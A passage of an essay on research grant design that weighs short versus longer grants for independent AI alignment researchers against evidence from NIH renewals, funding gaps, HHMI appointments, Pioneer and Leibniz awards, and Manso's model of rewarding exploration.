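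The Long-Term Future Fund's pay gave researchers another reason to leave. Evaluators usually offered around 70% of what they thought someone could earn in industry, to discourage people who were only after the money. A guest evaluator said 70% was still the norm after a successful first grant, though some grants paid more. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance.

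One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that funders lose good projects by insisting on results they can verify. Suppose a researcher wants a project in the top 10% for both importance and how easily a funder can understand it. If the two qualities are unrelated, only one project in a hundred qualifies. The participant suggested paying some motivated people a basic income for several years so that they could ignore the second requirement. The loss is smaller if important projects also tend to be easy to explain, but it could be larger in a field where companies already pay for the easily explained ones.

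### The case for short grants

A short grant is a cheap way to find out whether somebody is good at research. Under the earlier assumptions about newcomers, a funder that picks one of six at random has a 10% chance of picking someone very good. If it instead funds all six for six months and then continues with one who has checkable output, or with any of them if nobody does, the chance rises to 24%. At $5,000 a month per person, the six trials cost $180,000, as much as supporting one person for three years.

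This argument is much weaker for slow theoretical research. Under the earlier assumptions, the same trials raise the chance from 10% to only 12%. The funder still gets six people's research for its money, but learns almost nothing about which of them to keep funding.

Short grants also let a funder stop paying for failing work. In the 2023 discussion, one defender of short grants pointed out that $300,000 committed to an established person for three years can't go to a more promising newcomer in the second or third year. They also thought the most secure workplaces, such as government offices, were often the least productive. Someone else replied that job insecurity harms productivity and health, and that insecure grants deter good candidates with children or mortgages.

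Many funders don't have three years of money to promise. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund mostly raised what they would spend over the next year, and donors criticised them if they seemed to be holding on to money. In July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had about one month's spending in reserve, so any long commitment would have depended on donations it hadn't received.

The field was also changing quickly. In 2022, the fund made many grants for research into the inner workings of AI models. By early 2024, it had become stricter about such grants because other funders and employers had begun supporting the work, partly because of its grantees' results. A funder that had promised three years of money in 2022 would have found it harder to make that change. This is less of a concern for an agenda like Wentworth's or Kosoy's, which few other people were pursuing.

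### Notice, closing grants and monthly continuation

Most of the proposals in the 2023 discussion were meant to give researchers more security without committing funders for years. The simplest was a grant of two years or more that either side could end with notice. Another participant suggested tapering grants, so that $1 million for one year would automatically be followed by $200,000 the next. For an individual on $60,000 a year, the same ratio gives a closing grant of $12,000, or about ten weeks of funding at the original rate.

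Closing grants would be especially useful to theorists. A researcher who knows that a rejected renewal comes with ten weeks of funding has less reason to drop a hard problem for a quick one near the end of a grant. The researcher could also use the time to write up what didn't work, which would help other funders and anyone considering the same idea. If a fund turned down 30 renewals a year and paid each person for another three months, it would spend $450,000, about as much as 12 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. That is expensive for a small fund, but it could spend less by offering closing grants only to people who had already received a renewal.

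The defender of short grants proposed monthly grants that continue by default. The funder and researcher would roughly agree on what to expect, and the researcher would send regular updates instead of a full application. This resembles employment in the United States, where an employer can dismiss someone at short notice but most people expect to keep their jobs. Another participant observed that a one-year contract offers more legal protection, but many people would rather not reapply at the end of it.

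Adding three months' notice would make the proposal much better for researchers. A researcher on a six-month grant starts with six months of guaranteed pay and ends with none, an average of three. With monthly grants and three months' notice, they would always have three months guaranteed until the funder decided to stop. The funder would owe the same amount on average, and a fund whose donations stopped could start giving notice immediately.

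Monthly grants need evaluators who keep in touch with grantees. A half-hour conversation each month takes six hours a year, slightly less than evaluating two renewal applications at the Long-Term Future Fund's rough average of 3.4 hours each, so a fund could find the time for people who would otherwise apply every six months. But for a single six-month grant, the calls would add three hours and nearly double the evaluator's work. One former grantee liked the idea but thought it would depend on the quality of the evaluators, who were already in short supply.

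Frequent contact could also make things worse for theorists if evaluators expected a result every month. Evaluators would need to accept a page of failed attempts as a good update, which requires someone who can tell whether the attempts were worth making. Habryka could not have judged this alone for Kosoy's work, but the fund could have paid one of her referees to read her notes.

Some improvements don't require new kinds of grants. One participant suggested bridge loans for people whose money was late. Habryka liked the idea, and offered advances to some Lightspeed grantees while they waited. He was also willing to tell applicants their chances of getting funding, which for some were above 95%. An estimate three months before a grant ends would let a researcher decide whether to carry on with a difficult problem or start looking for a job.

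## Renewal of US biomedical grants: risk and gaps in funding

Economists have studied whether researchers with R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are more likely to lose them if they take risks, and what happens to people whose money arrives late. AI safety funds have not measured either for their own grants.

To renew an R01, a researcher submits a new proposal, and a panel of about twenty scientists considers it along with the results of the last grant. Two to five of them read it closely and write critiques. After a discussion, the whole panel scores it on a nine-point scale. NIH averages the scores and funds proposals roughly in order of their averages until the money runs out.

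In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding that began between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45% of them. Azoulay had earlier helped compare R01 holders with Howard Hughes investigators, who have longer terms, but that study couldn't show whether NIH's reviewers penalize risk.

### Four measures of risk

Researchers outside NIH can't normally see rejected applications or individual reviewers' scores, so Azoulay and Greenblatt estimated how risky each grant was from the papers it produced. They used four measures because scientists don't agree on how to define risk in research.

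The extreme outcomes score is the gap in citation percentile between a grant's most-cited and least-cited papers, with each paper ranked against others of the same age. A grant whose most-cited paper is at the 95th percentile and least-cited at the 10th scores 85. Disruptiveness is high when later papers cite a grant's work but not the older papers it built on, which suggests that the grant's work has replaced that older research.

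Pivoting measures how far an investigator has moved from their earlier work. Professional indexers give each biomedical paper about a dozen subject keywords, and pivoting is the share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. For example, a biologist known for studying insulin in mice who publishes on insulin in zebrafish has used a new pair. Standing out measures distance from the field, using the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other successful proposal from the same panel and NIH institute that year.

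Azoulay and Greenblatt then compared otherwise similar investigators by controlling for career age, gender, degree type, past citations, past NIH funding, the university's NIH funding, the year, the grant's length, and the panel and institute responsible for it. In a second analysis, they also controlled for how many papers the investigator published during the grant and how prestigious the journals were.

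The results below, in percentage points, come from the February 2025 version of the paper. The first two columns of figures compare each group's renewal rate with that of grants in the middle of the scale.

| Measure | Lowest-risk tenth | Highest-risk tenth | Difference | Difference after controlling for publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruptiveness | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
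| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The tenths for disruptiveness are based on all biomedical papers published that year, and a grant's group depends on its most disruptive paper. The other measures compare grants with one another. Fewer than half of all grants are renewed, so a difference of 9.5 percentage points is about a fifth of the usual renewal rate.

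NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers were novel, meaning that they used keyword pairs that had entered biomedicine within the past three years. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Renewal was less likely when investigators left their own subject or worked where nobody else did, but they could apparently do well by joining a new subject that others were also joining.

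### Whether reviewers punished risk

Reviewers may dislike risk, or risky projects may have produced fewer results by the time of renewal. The last column of the table helps separate these explanations because it compares investigators with similar publication records.

The difference falls by more than half for both extreme outcomes and disruptiveness, so the publication record could explain much of the apparent penalty on these two measures. Part of the extreme-outcomes measure has little to do with risk, since a grant with ten papers will usually have a wider gap between its best and worst papers than a grant with two. On disruptiveness, the most disruptive grants no longer do worse than those in the middle, but the least disruptive grants still do better.

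Differences in publication record can't explain the penalty for changing research direction, which grows from 6.9 to 9.2 points. Investigators who changed direction were less likely to keep their grants than others who had published about as much in similar journals. The penalty was about the same whether or not the original proposal had announced a change of direction, so reviewers weren't just punishing people for departing from their plans.

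But someone who has moved to a new subject may have little reason to renew the old grant and may apply for a new one instead. The data would count this as a failure to renew, because they don't show who applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most holders did apply, because the renewal rate in their data was 35.9%, close to the 34.5% of renewal applications that NIH funded in 2015. If many holders had not applied, the renewal rate should have been well below the share of applications funded. This comparison covers all holders together, so the people who pivoted could still have applied less often than everyone else.

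Controlling for publications is a problem because risk affects how much an investigator publishes. If a risky project and a safe one have each produced six papers, the investigator with the risky one may be more talented or may have been lucky, so comparing the two mixes up the effects of risk, talent and luck. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore report the results with and without this control, and describe them as associations that don't establish cause.

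They conclude that NIH peer review does penalise risk, and that their figures probably understate the penalty. The data leave out proposals that NIH turned down and grants that produced no papers, which would include some of the worst failures. They also suspect, for two reasons, that the penalty is larger than it should be.

The penalty for risk-taking was larger for new investigators on most of the measures. Reviewers know least about these people, so Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a sensible funder would be especially willing to let them experiment. However, knowing little about an investigator also gives reviewers good reason to put more weight on the results of their only grant, so the larger penalty could come from reasonable caution.

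The other reason to think reviewers demand more of risky proposals is that, among the grants NIH renewed, patents cited work from the riskier ones more often. A higher standard should make the risky proposals that pass better on average, but an equal standard can do the same. Suppose three safe proposals are worth 4, 5 and 6, and three risky ones are worth 1, 5 and 9. If reviewers approve everything worth at least 5, the approved safe proposals average 5.5 and the approved risky ones average 7. The patent result also reversed for extreme outcomes once Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for earlier productivity.

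In the latest revision, Azoulay and Greenblatt still conclude that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates on all four measures of risk, but they are more cautious about novelty. In the 2025 abstract, they reported a larger penalty for new investigators and in more novel areas of research. They now write that the penalty is sharper for new investigators but only "tends to be sharper" for more novel research. This fits their detailed 2025 results better, because the extra penalty in novel areas appeared on only two of the measures, pivoting and standing out. They also removed from the abstract a sentence that linked the findings to scientists' complaints that research institutions discourage exploration.

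The revision also defines risk-taking as an investigator's advance choice to work on something with a wider or less predictable range of outcomes than the alternatives. Pivoting and standing out fit this definition fairly well, since investigators choose their subjects. Extreme outcomes and disruptiveness depend on how other scientists later receive the work, so they also measure luck.

Better data could settle some of this. In a policy paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed using NIH's internal records, which include unsuccessful applications, and running randomised trials of changes to peer review. The records would show whether people who pivoted had applied for renewal. Their grant applications, written before the results were known, would show how much risk they planned to take.

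An experiment described in *Peer review* (2022) gives more direct evidence about reviewers. Scientists read mock comments on grant proposals, in which the experimenters had varied the risks and weaknesses. The risks predicted the scientists' scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did. A shortage of results can't explain this, because the experimenters wrote the comments. But a weakness in a proposal is not the same as an ambitious aim, and reviewers should mark down some risks, such as a method that is unlikely to work.

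### How scientists choose between disputed proposals

*Choose Your Moments*, by the economists Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, reports that reviewers slightly prefer proposals that divide their colleagues, though reviewers who dislike risk might be expected to avoid them.

The economists asked 313 biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants to act as the official who decides what to fund. Each scientist ranked four proposals at a time, in four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real NIH grants, but the economists invented the reviewers' scores and assigned them at random. For every proposal, the scientists saw 30 scores, their average and a measure of how much they varied. Because the scores were random, the economists could separate the appeal of a high average from the appeal of disagreement among reviewers.

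A proposal's average score affected scientists' choices much more than the variance of its scores. When the average rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between proposals), the chance that a scientist chose the proposal rose by 18 percentage points from a baseline of 33%. A one-standard-deviation rise in the variance added 1.8 percentage points. Scientists would therefore accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance.

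For instance, on a scale where 9 is best, a proposal that every reviewer scores 7 has a variance of zero. If half the reviewers give it 5 and the other half give it 9, the average is still 7 but the variance is about 4. Given how the scientists traded average score against variance, they would find the divided proposal as attractive as the unanimous one if its average were 6.6. NIH's usual rule would rank the divided proposal lower if its average were anything below 7.

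Scientists' preference for disagreement was stronger when a proposal was closer to their own research. This is surprising, because experts often judge proposals in their own area more harshly. The economists estimated that when money is tight, following the whole group's preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, while following only those of the scientists with the most relevant expertise would change about 10%.

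The economists asked a separate group of 250 scientists to choose four of ten proposals, then to say which one they would drop if the budget shrank and which they would add if it grew. The scientists tended to drop more disputed proposals, but they didn't make up for this by adding disputed ones when the budget grew. This finding has become more relevant since the experiment, as grants have become harder to win. According to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by AONL, an association of US nurse leaders, the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, and the success rate for established investigators fell from 27% to 20%.

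The scientists weren't spending real money, and only about 9% of those invited completed either experiment. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of risk, because reviewers may all agree that a proposal is unlikely to succeed, or disagree about a safe one because some find it dull. The experiment doesn't test whether disputed projects turn out better, and Wang's study of rejected AI papers gave little reason to think they do.

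This preference is compatible with the harsh scoring in the earlier experiment with mock comments. A scientist may mark down a risky proposal but still think that a strong supporter on another panel might have noticed something others missed. A fund that wants to support more high-risk projects may therefore do so more easily by changing how it combines scores than by asking reviewers to be bolder.

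### What happens when a renewal arrives late

A lab can go without money for a while even if its grant is eventually renewed. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) follows the people who worked in labs during such gaps.

Tham and colleagues looked only at R01s that NIH renewed in the same fiscal year as they expired. Labs that lost their grants may have been doing weaker research, which would have made comparing them with labs that kept theirs misleading. The study counted a delay of at least 30 days between the two funding periods as an interruption. About 20% of the renewals had one, and the median interruption lasted 88 days. Some delays happened because Congress passed the federal budget late, and others because the investigator had to revise and resubmit the application.

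Tham and colleagues used payment records from research universities to identify everyone paid from a lab's NIH grants in the year before its R01 expired. They traced these people through US tax and employment records from 2005 to 2018. Their main sample had about 4,200 people from 600 labs with a single R01. Around a fifth were faculty, 31% were graduate students or postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), and the rest were mostly technicians and other staff. They compared how employment and pay changed after the expiry date for people in labs with and without an interruption in funding.

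People in labs whose funding was interrupted became three percentage points more likely to have no US earnings in a given year, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was 6.1 points for students and postdocs, and Tham and colleagues found no effect on faculty. They estimated from census records that about half of the people who left US employment because of an interruption had left the country. Most also published less than before, so they hadn't simply continued the same research abroad.

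People from interrupted labs who stayed in the US workforce earned 20% less than people from labs without an interruption. Students, postdocs and other non-faculty staff had the largest losses. This estimate is less secure than the employment result because it covers only people who worked in the United States every year after the interruption. Leaving out the people who left could distort the comparison if they would have earned unusually high or low salaries.

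If a fifth of the 4,200 were in interrupted labs, an increase of three percentage points amounts to only about 25 people. The overall effect is fairly convincing, but the estimates of where these people went and how much they published are based on very few careers.

A tendency for weaker labs to have more delays probably doesn't explain the results. Among labs with one R01, the interrupted ones had published more beforehand, about 12 papers a year compared with nine in the uninterrupted ones. The results also held when Tham and colleagues controlled for the number of times an investigator had resubmitted. Most importantly, they found no effect on employment or pay among about 13,500 people in labs with more than one R01. If delays were merely a sign of a weak lab, these people should have suffered too.

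During a funding gap, a lab with a second grant can move salaries onto it, but a lab with only one often has to let people go. Universities sometimes provide bridge funding, but the lab heads Tham and colleagues interviewed said it was unlikely to be enough to keep staff. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, perhaps because people start to leave before they know how long the gap will be. One lab head described a technician who had already started another job when the money arrived. A union contract required another lab head to give staff six months' warning if funding wasn't secure.

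The estimates by Tham and colleagues miss some of the harm. If a postdoc leaves because a renewal is uncertain and the money then arrives on time, the lab counts as having had no interruption.

### How independent researchers differ from R01 holders

Independent researchers apply for renewals, as R01 holders do, but they often depend on a single grant, like postdocs in small labs. R01 holders usually have university posts, which is probably why gaps had no measurable effect on faculty. Tham and colleagues' results for postdocs are therefore a better guide than those for faculty to how a gap would affect someone like Nadia, the hypothetical alignment researcher. Her gap lasted three months, about the median in their study, and left her with no income.

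The people who left interrupted labs and stayed in the US workforce generally ended up earning less, but an alignment researcher who takes a software job may earn much more than the grant paid. A funding gap could therefore cost the researcher less money but make them more likely to leave research for good.

The results on risk are harder to apply to Nadia. On average, the investigators in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data started a funding period almost 19 years after their final degree and had already published 56 papers. Only about 40% of the papers they published during the period came from the grant. If a risky project failed, they usually had other work to show, while Nadia would have only one blog post and her notebook.

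R01 holders also have more time to recover from a failed idea than researchers on six-month grants. The funding periods in the study averaged about 3.7 years, so an investigator could spend the first year on something that didn't work and still have more than two years to produce results. A six-month grant doesn't allow this, which suggests that its holders are under more pressure to choose safe problems. The study doesn't compare R01s with grants that short, so it can't show how much more.

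NIH's smaller R21 grant lasts up to two years and is somewhat closer to what independent researchers receive. Another policy paper from Brookings (2023) argues that R21s are too small and short to encourage risky research. Scientists often use them to prepare an R01 application, so they have a strong incentive to publish quickly. This argument is based on incentives rather than data on what R21 holders choose to study, but the same incentive applies to anyone whose next grant depends on the results of a short one.

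For an independent researcher, the nearest equivalent of a lab's second R01 is a second funder. Kosoy had one when MIRI paid half of her stipend. A second funder protects a researcher from a late renewal only if the two grants end at different times, because otherwise both sources of income can stop in the same month.

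## Howard Hughes investigators: longer terms and tolerance of early failure

Researchers who must show results after a few months have good reason to avoid problems that take longer, even important ones. The economist Gustavo Manso worked out what an employer would have to offer for them to take on such problems. The best-known test of his ideas compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, with similar scientists supported by NIH.

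### Manso's model

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a person who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. They can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new one whose chance is uncertain. The new method seems less likely to work at first, but if it succeeds once, it then seems more likely to work than the conventional one. A sensible explorer tries the new method in the first period, keeps it if it works, and otherwise returns to the conventional one.

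Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70%. Using the conventional method twice produces one success on average. Trying the new method first does better on average if its initial chance is at least 42%, so it is worth accepting a chance of success up to eight percentage points lower in the first period to learn about the new method. With more periods, it would be worth giving up more, because the researcher could use a discovery for longer.

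The employer can't see which method the person uses, or whether they are working at all, and can only pay for results. Paying for an early success would encourage the conventional method, because it is more likely to succeed early. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success by itself and rewards success in the second period. A person who succeeds only in the second period earns more than one who succeeds only in the first. If the new method is risky enough, an early failure is better evidence of exploration than two successes, and the employer may even need to pay for the failure.

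These terms only work if the employer commits to them in advance. Under a series of one-period contracts, rewarding success encourages the conventional method, and rewarding failure encourages doing nothing. Manso shows that such contracts make exploration more expensive to encourage, or impossible to encourage if the new method takes much more effort. For conventional work, one-period contracts do as well as a long one.

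The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idleness but also pushes people towards conventional methods. Which effect is larger depends on whom the employer has hired. The Long-Term Future Fund's modest pay probably deterred most people who wanted to be paid without working. For the rest, the threat of losing a renewal may mainly have discouraged risk.

Explorers also need timely feedback, because they can't abandon a failing method if they don't know it is failing. So a funder who promises two years of money but never discusses the research with the grantee has followed only part of Manso's advice.

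It can be hard to convince people that failure is acceptable. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank, which wouldn't accept them if they failed too often.

### A choice between safe and risky work

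The employer in Manso's model sets wages, whereas a research funder rewards people mainly by renewing their grants. For example, a hypothetical researcher has a six-month grant and hopes for another. Safe work yields results worth 1 in each six-month period. A risky agenda produces no results by six months and has a 25% chance of yielding results worth 12 at twelve months.

If the researcher is certain of a full year's funding, the risky agenda has an expected value of 3 and the safe work is worth 2. But if the probability that the funder renews a grant with no visible results is *q*, the risky agenda is worth 3*q*, which is more than the safe work only when *q* is above two thirds. At even odds of renewal, the researcher should choose the safe work, and the funder gets 2 instead of 3.

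This assumes that safe work always leads to renewal. If safe work is renewed only 80% of the time, it is worth 1.8, and the risky agenda is worth more when *q* is above 60%. The comparison also assumes that the researcher cares about the average result. Even with a full year guaranteed, the risky agenda produces nothing three times out of four, so a researcher who mainly wants a third grant will still choose the safe work unless the funder also tolerates failure at that renewal.

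At six months, the funder must decide whether to renew grants to researchers who have no results yet. Another six months of the risky agenda would be worth 3, and funding someone else's safe work would be worth 1. But some of the researchers without results may have done nothing. If the funder can't tell which, it should renew their grants when more than a third of them are working on something like the risky agenda.

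The funder's policy affects whether it is worthwhile to renew researchers who have no early results. If researchers expect leniency, many will try risky research, and renewing their grants will be worthwhile. If they expect to lose their funding, they will choose safe work, and most of those without results at six months will be idle or unproductive. The funder will then be right to turn them down, but it will never learn what risky research the others would have tried under a more lenient policy.

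In a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly dropping those that show little promise. José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding on his blog Nintil, raises a similar objection to this model. He argues that scientists consider how long the funder will support a project before they propose it, so slow projects may never reach the funder.

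### The two funders' terms

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The terms below come partly from Ricón's account, and the R01 renewal rate is Azoulay and Greenblatt's figure for 1980 to 2015.

| | HHMI | NIH's R01 |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A scientist with a broad programme | A specific project |
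| Length of a term | Five years, later seven | Usually four or five years, formerly often shorter |
| Share renewed | Over 80% | 45% |
| After a failed renewal | Two more years of funding while the scientist winds down | No equivalent |

HHMI investigators stay at their universities, and the institute pays their salary and part of their research costs. Half of them keep the funding for at least 16 years. Investigators considered the first review fairly lax, because reviewers cared more about whether someone had started uncertain new projects than about what they had achieved. Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that performance influenced the second review much more than the first.

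The economists describe the typical R01 as lasting three years. Ricón objects that fewer than 10% of R01s were that short by 2011, and attributes the three-year figure to including grants from as far back as 1960. Funding periods in Azoulay and Greenblatt's later study averaged 3.7 years. HHMI's initial term was therefore only a year or two longer than many R01s, and the two programs differed more in what happened when a term ended.

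HHMI can be lenient at the first review because it appoints scientists who have already made a major discovery. The Long-Term Future Fund took chances on newcomers and left much of the judging until later, so it set a higher bar for the first renewal than for the first grant. The money HHMI gives investigators to wind down their work is a generous version of the closing grants that some people have proposed for independent researchers.

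### How the investigators did

HHMI chose unusually successful scientists, so a simple comparison with other prizewinners would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory, past R01 funding and number of high-impact papers published as head of a lab. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked most like HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's work changed after the appointment date.

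By their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. After adjusting for age, the investigators also wrote 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their subject keywords were newer than the prizewinners' and changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

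The economists treat the extra failures as evidence of risk-taking, since selecting brilliant people would not by itself obviously lead to more failures. But the investigators were also publishing more. If someone who would have written 100 papers, including 20 failures, instead writes 139 with 27 failures, the failure rate falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. The number of most-cited papers increased much faster than the total, which is better evidence of a change in approach.

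The evidence that investigators moved to newer topics is weaker. Ricón puts the difference in the age of their keywords at about 0.027 years, or ten days, and notes that it wasn't statistically significant under the more cautious of the economists' methods.

### Whether HHMI chose better scientists

Ricón accepts that HHMI investigators are more accomplished than the prizewinners, but doubts that the study shows how much of the difference is due to HHMI. The next table gives his unadjusted comparison of the average investigator with the average prizewinner. A figure of 2 means the investigator had twice as much.

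| | Before appointment | Career total |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

The investigators were already far ahead in top papers before their appointment, and their lead then grew by more than the table suggests, because the career totals include papers from before the appointment. If the prizewinners wrote half their top papers before that date, the ratio for later papers alone would be about 3.0, a third higher than the earlier 2.28. That increase is sizeable but well short of 96%.

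The economists' results also vary by method. According to Ricón, the figure of about 96% comes from a method that they admit is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Their other method gives an increase of 43%. MIT News reported the higher figure, describing it as about twice as many highly influential papers.

Neither method can adjust for things that HHMI's selectors noticed but the economists couldn't measure. HHMI interviews its candidates, and the economists' model explains only 16% of the variation in who gets appointed. Ricón compares the problem to picking investment managers by their past returns. Some will have been skilled and others lucky, and only the skilled ones will keep doing well.

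Suppose the investigators and the prizewinners had each published an average of four top papers. HHMI has picked people who can keep up that rate. Half of the prizewinners can too, but the others were lucky and will now publish two. The prizewinners' average falls to three while the investigators' stays at four, so the appointment appears to raise output by a third even if it had no effect. The prizewinners' number of top papers did in fact fall, and Ricón notes that the study doesn't explain why.

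Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. Before the appointments, the two groups had worked on equally novel topics and had been cited by a similar range of journals, so the investigators had shown no special taste for exploration. The committees that awarded the early-career prizes often included the same kinds of people as HHMI's committees, or even the same individuals, so HHMI's committees were unlikely to be much better at spotting explorers. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply.

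Ricón finds the last point unconvincing, because universities that knew what HHMI liked would nominate adventurous people anyway. HHMI has since let scientists apply for themselves. The economists acknowledge they can't rule out that the committee was good at recognising people who were about to make discoveries. HHMI looks for this talent in its reviewers, so the true effect of an appointment is probably smaller than 96%, though the study can't show by how much.

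### Money, freedom and prestige

Even if HHMI caused the whole effect, something other than the longer term or the gentle first review could be responsible. Ricón estimates that an investigator gets about $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2015 was worth a little over $400,000. HHMI also lets investigators change direction without asking and requires them to spend at least 75% of their time on research.

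Prestige probably helped too. HHMI investigators trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison scientists. The economists suggest that talented students who like to explore may have sought out HHMI labs. Some of the investigators' best papers may therefore have depended on students who would have gone elsewhere if the appointment had brought the same money and time but no prestige.

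The NIH Director's Pioneer Award also supports a scientist's broad plans, but for a shorter term than HHMI, with about $700,000 a year for up to five years. Ricón discusses an evaluation that compared 35 people who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists, R01 holders with similar records and a random selection of R01 holders. The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers by scientists in all five groups.

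The experts rated the Pioneers' work well above that of similar R01 holders and only slightly below that of HHMI investigators, whose funding usually lasts far longer. The small gap between Pioneers and HHMI investigators could mean that most of the benefit comes from the first five years, or that both programmes are good at picking people. Comparing the winners with the finalists should have helped to separate these explanations, but the finalists had weaker records to begin with.

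About 80% of rejected Pioneer Award applicants still pursued their ideas at least partly, with other grants or without funding, and 24% pursued them completely. The award may therefore have changed what people worked on less than its winners' success suggests. A rejection is more likely to end the project of an independent researcher who has no other grant.

### Later studies of grant length

The Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, gives leading researchers money to spend on any research they like. In 2007, the German Research Foundation raised the prize from €1.55 million over five years to €2.5 million over seven, partly because earlier winners had found five years too short for some projects. The change allowed an economist to compare similar scientists who had different amounts of time. *Truly Legendary Freedom* (Wilhelm, 2019), a preliminary draft of that study,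 covers 257 winners, 36 of them from after the change.

The later winners published about six fewer papers a year than would otherwise have been expected, a fall of around 65% relative to the average. But they more than doubled their number of papers in the top 1% of journals, though their work was no more novel. All had won the same prize through the same selection process, so Ricón's main criticism of the HHMI study applies less strongly here, but 36 people is a small group.

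Wilhelm also tried to separate the effects of time and money. Because inflation had eroded the prize, the winners from 1986 to 1992 had nearly as much to spend in real terms as those from 2007 onwards, but two years less to spend it in. The extra time made little difference. Wilhelm tested extra money without extra time by comparing the early winners with those from 2000 to 2006, and found little difference there either. Only the combination had a clear effect. The comparison of time alone is the weakest part of the analysis, because the two groups were about twenty years apart and academic publishing changed a great deal in between.

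A theorist on an individual grant needs money mainly to live on, so more time requires more money. Extending the grant of Nadia, the hypothetical alignment researcher, from six months to a year means paying her another $30,000. Without it, she would have to live on $2,500 a month. Wilhelm's finding that time alone did little therefore isn't evidence that a longer grant at the same monthly rate wouldn't help her.

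HHMI investigators published more papers after their appointment, while the later Leibniz winners published fewer. Wilhelm thinks the most likely reason is that HHMI reviews its investigators and can renew their funding, whereas the Leibniz Prize isn't renewable. By Manso's reasoning, the prize tolerates failure but doesn't reward later success, which might explain why its winners didn't become more adventurous. They were also 45 on average, and most were already tenured professors, who had less to fear from failure. In survey experiments, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that longer grants made professors more willing to take risks mainly if they had tenure.

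Evidence about less established scientists is thinner. The US National Cancer Institute gives some new investigators an award that adds two years to the usual five-year R01. *From improvised to intentional*, an article about the careers of doctors who do research, reports that this raised the share who won a second R01 by nearly 40%, to almost 35% within four years, which implies an earlier share of about 25%. Winning another grant isn't the same as doing better research, and the institute may have given the extra years to people who were likely to succeed anyway.

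Li and Bai (2025), in *The influence of grant renewal on research content*, compared scientists whose first R01 grant from NIH was renewed with similar scientists whose first R01 was not. Those with renewals were less likely to change topic and worked on a narrower range of subjects, but their research was more novel. Their narrower focus is unsurprising, because a renewal pays for more of the same work, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was less likely to renew the grants of people who changed direction. The greater novelty suggests that continued funding can help somebody find new things within one subject, which is what researchers like Wentworth or Kosoy, who pursue a single agenda for many years, would hope for.

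Ricón suggested studying NIH's own staff scientists, who don't have to apply for grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* has since compared 1,594 of their projects with 97,054 at universities and elsewhere, and found that the staff scientists' projects influenced later clinical research more per dollar. But these scientists also work in government laboratories with different goals, so job security is only one possible reason for the difference.

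### Whether more funders should copy HHMI

Ricón reports that Azoulay himself was unsure how well the HHMI model would work on a larger scale. HHMI supports only about 250 people at a time, and a funder that appointed ten times as many would have to include scientists with weaker records. With long terms and lenient reviews, it would then keep funding more people whose work was unproductive.

Generous awards also leave less money for other researchers. The 35 Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers with their awards, and NIH could have expected about twice as many by spending the same money on randomly chosen R01s. Total citations would probably have been higher too. The Pioneers produced more very highly cited papers per scientist, but Ricón found no figures for how many each programme produced per dollar, the figure a funder looking for breakthroughs would most want.

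*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* examined which life science grants led to work on topics that were just emerging, a measure closer to novelty. Scientists with larger grants produced more of this work, but the smallest grants produced the most for the money. Schemes that gave small amounts to a wide range of people without outstanding records were particularly effective. This supports the Long-Term Future Fund's policy of making many small first grants, but doesn't show how long those grants should last.

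Canada could have provided better evidence about how such grants work at scale. Its health research agency spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year grants that supported scientists' whole programmes, then ended the scheme because of inequalities in who received them. Ricón could find no analysis of whether the grants led to better research.

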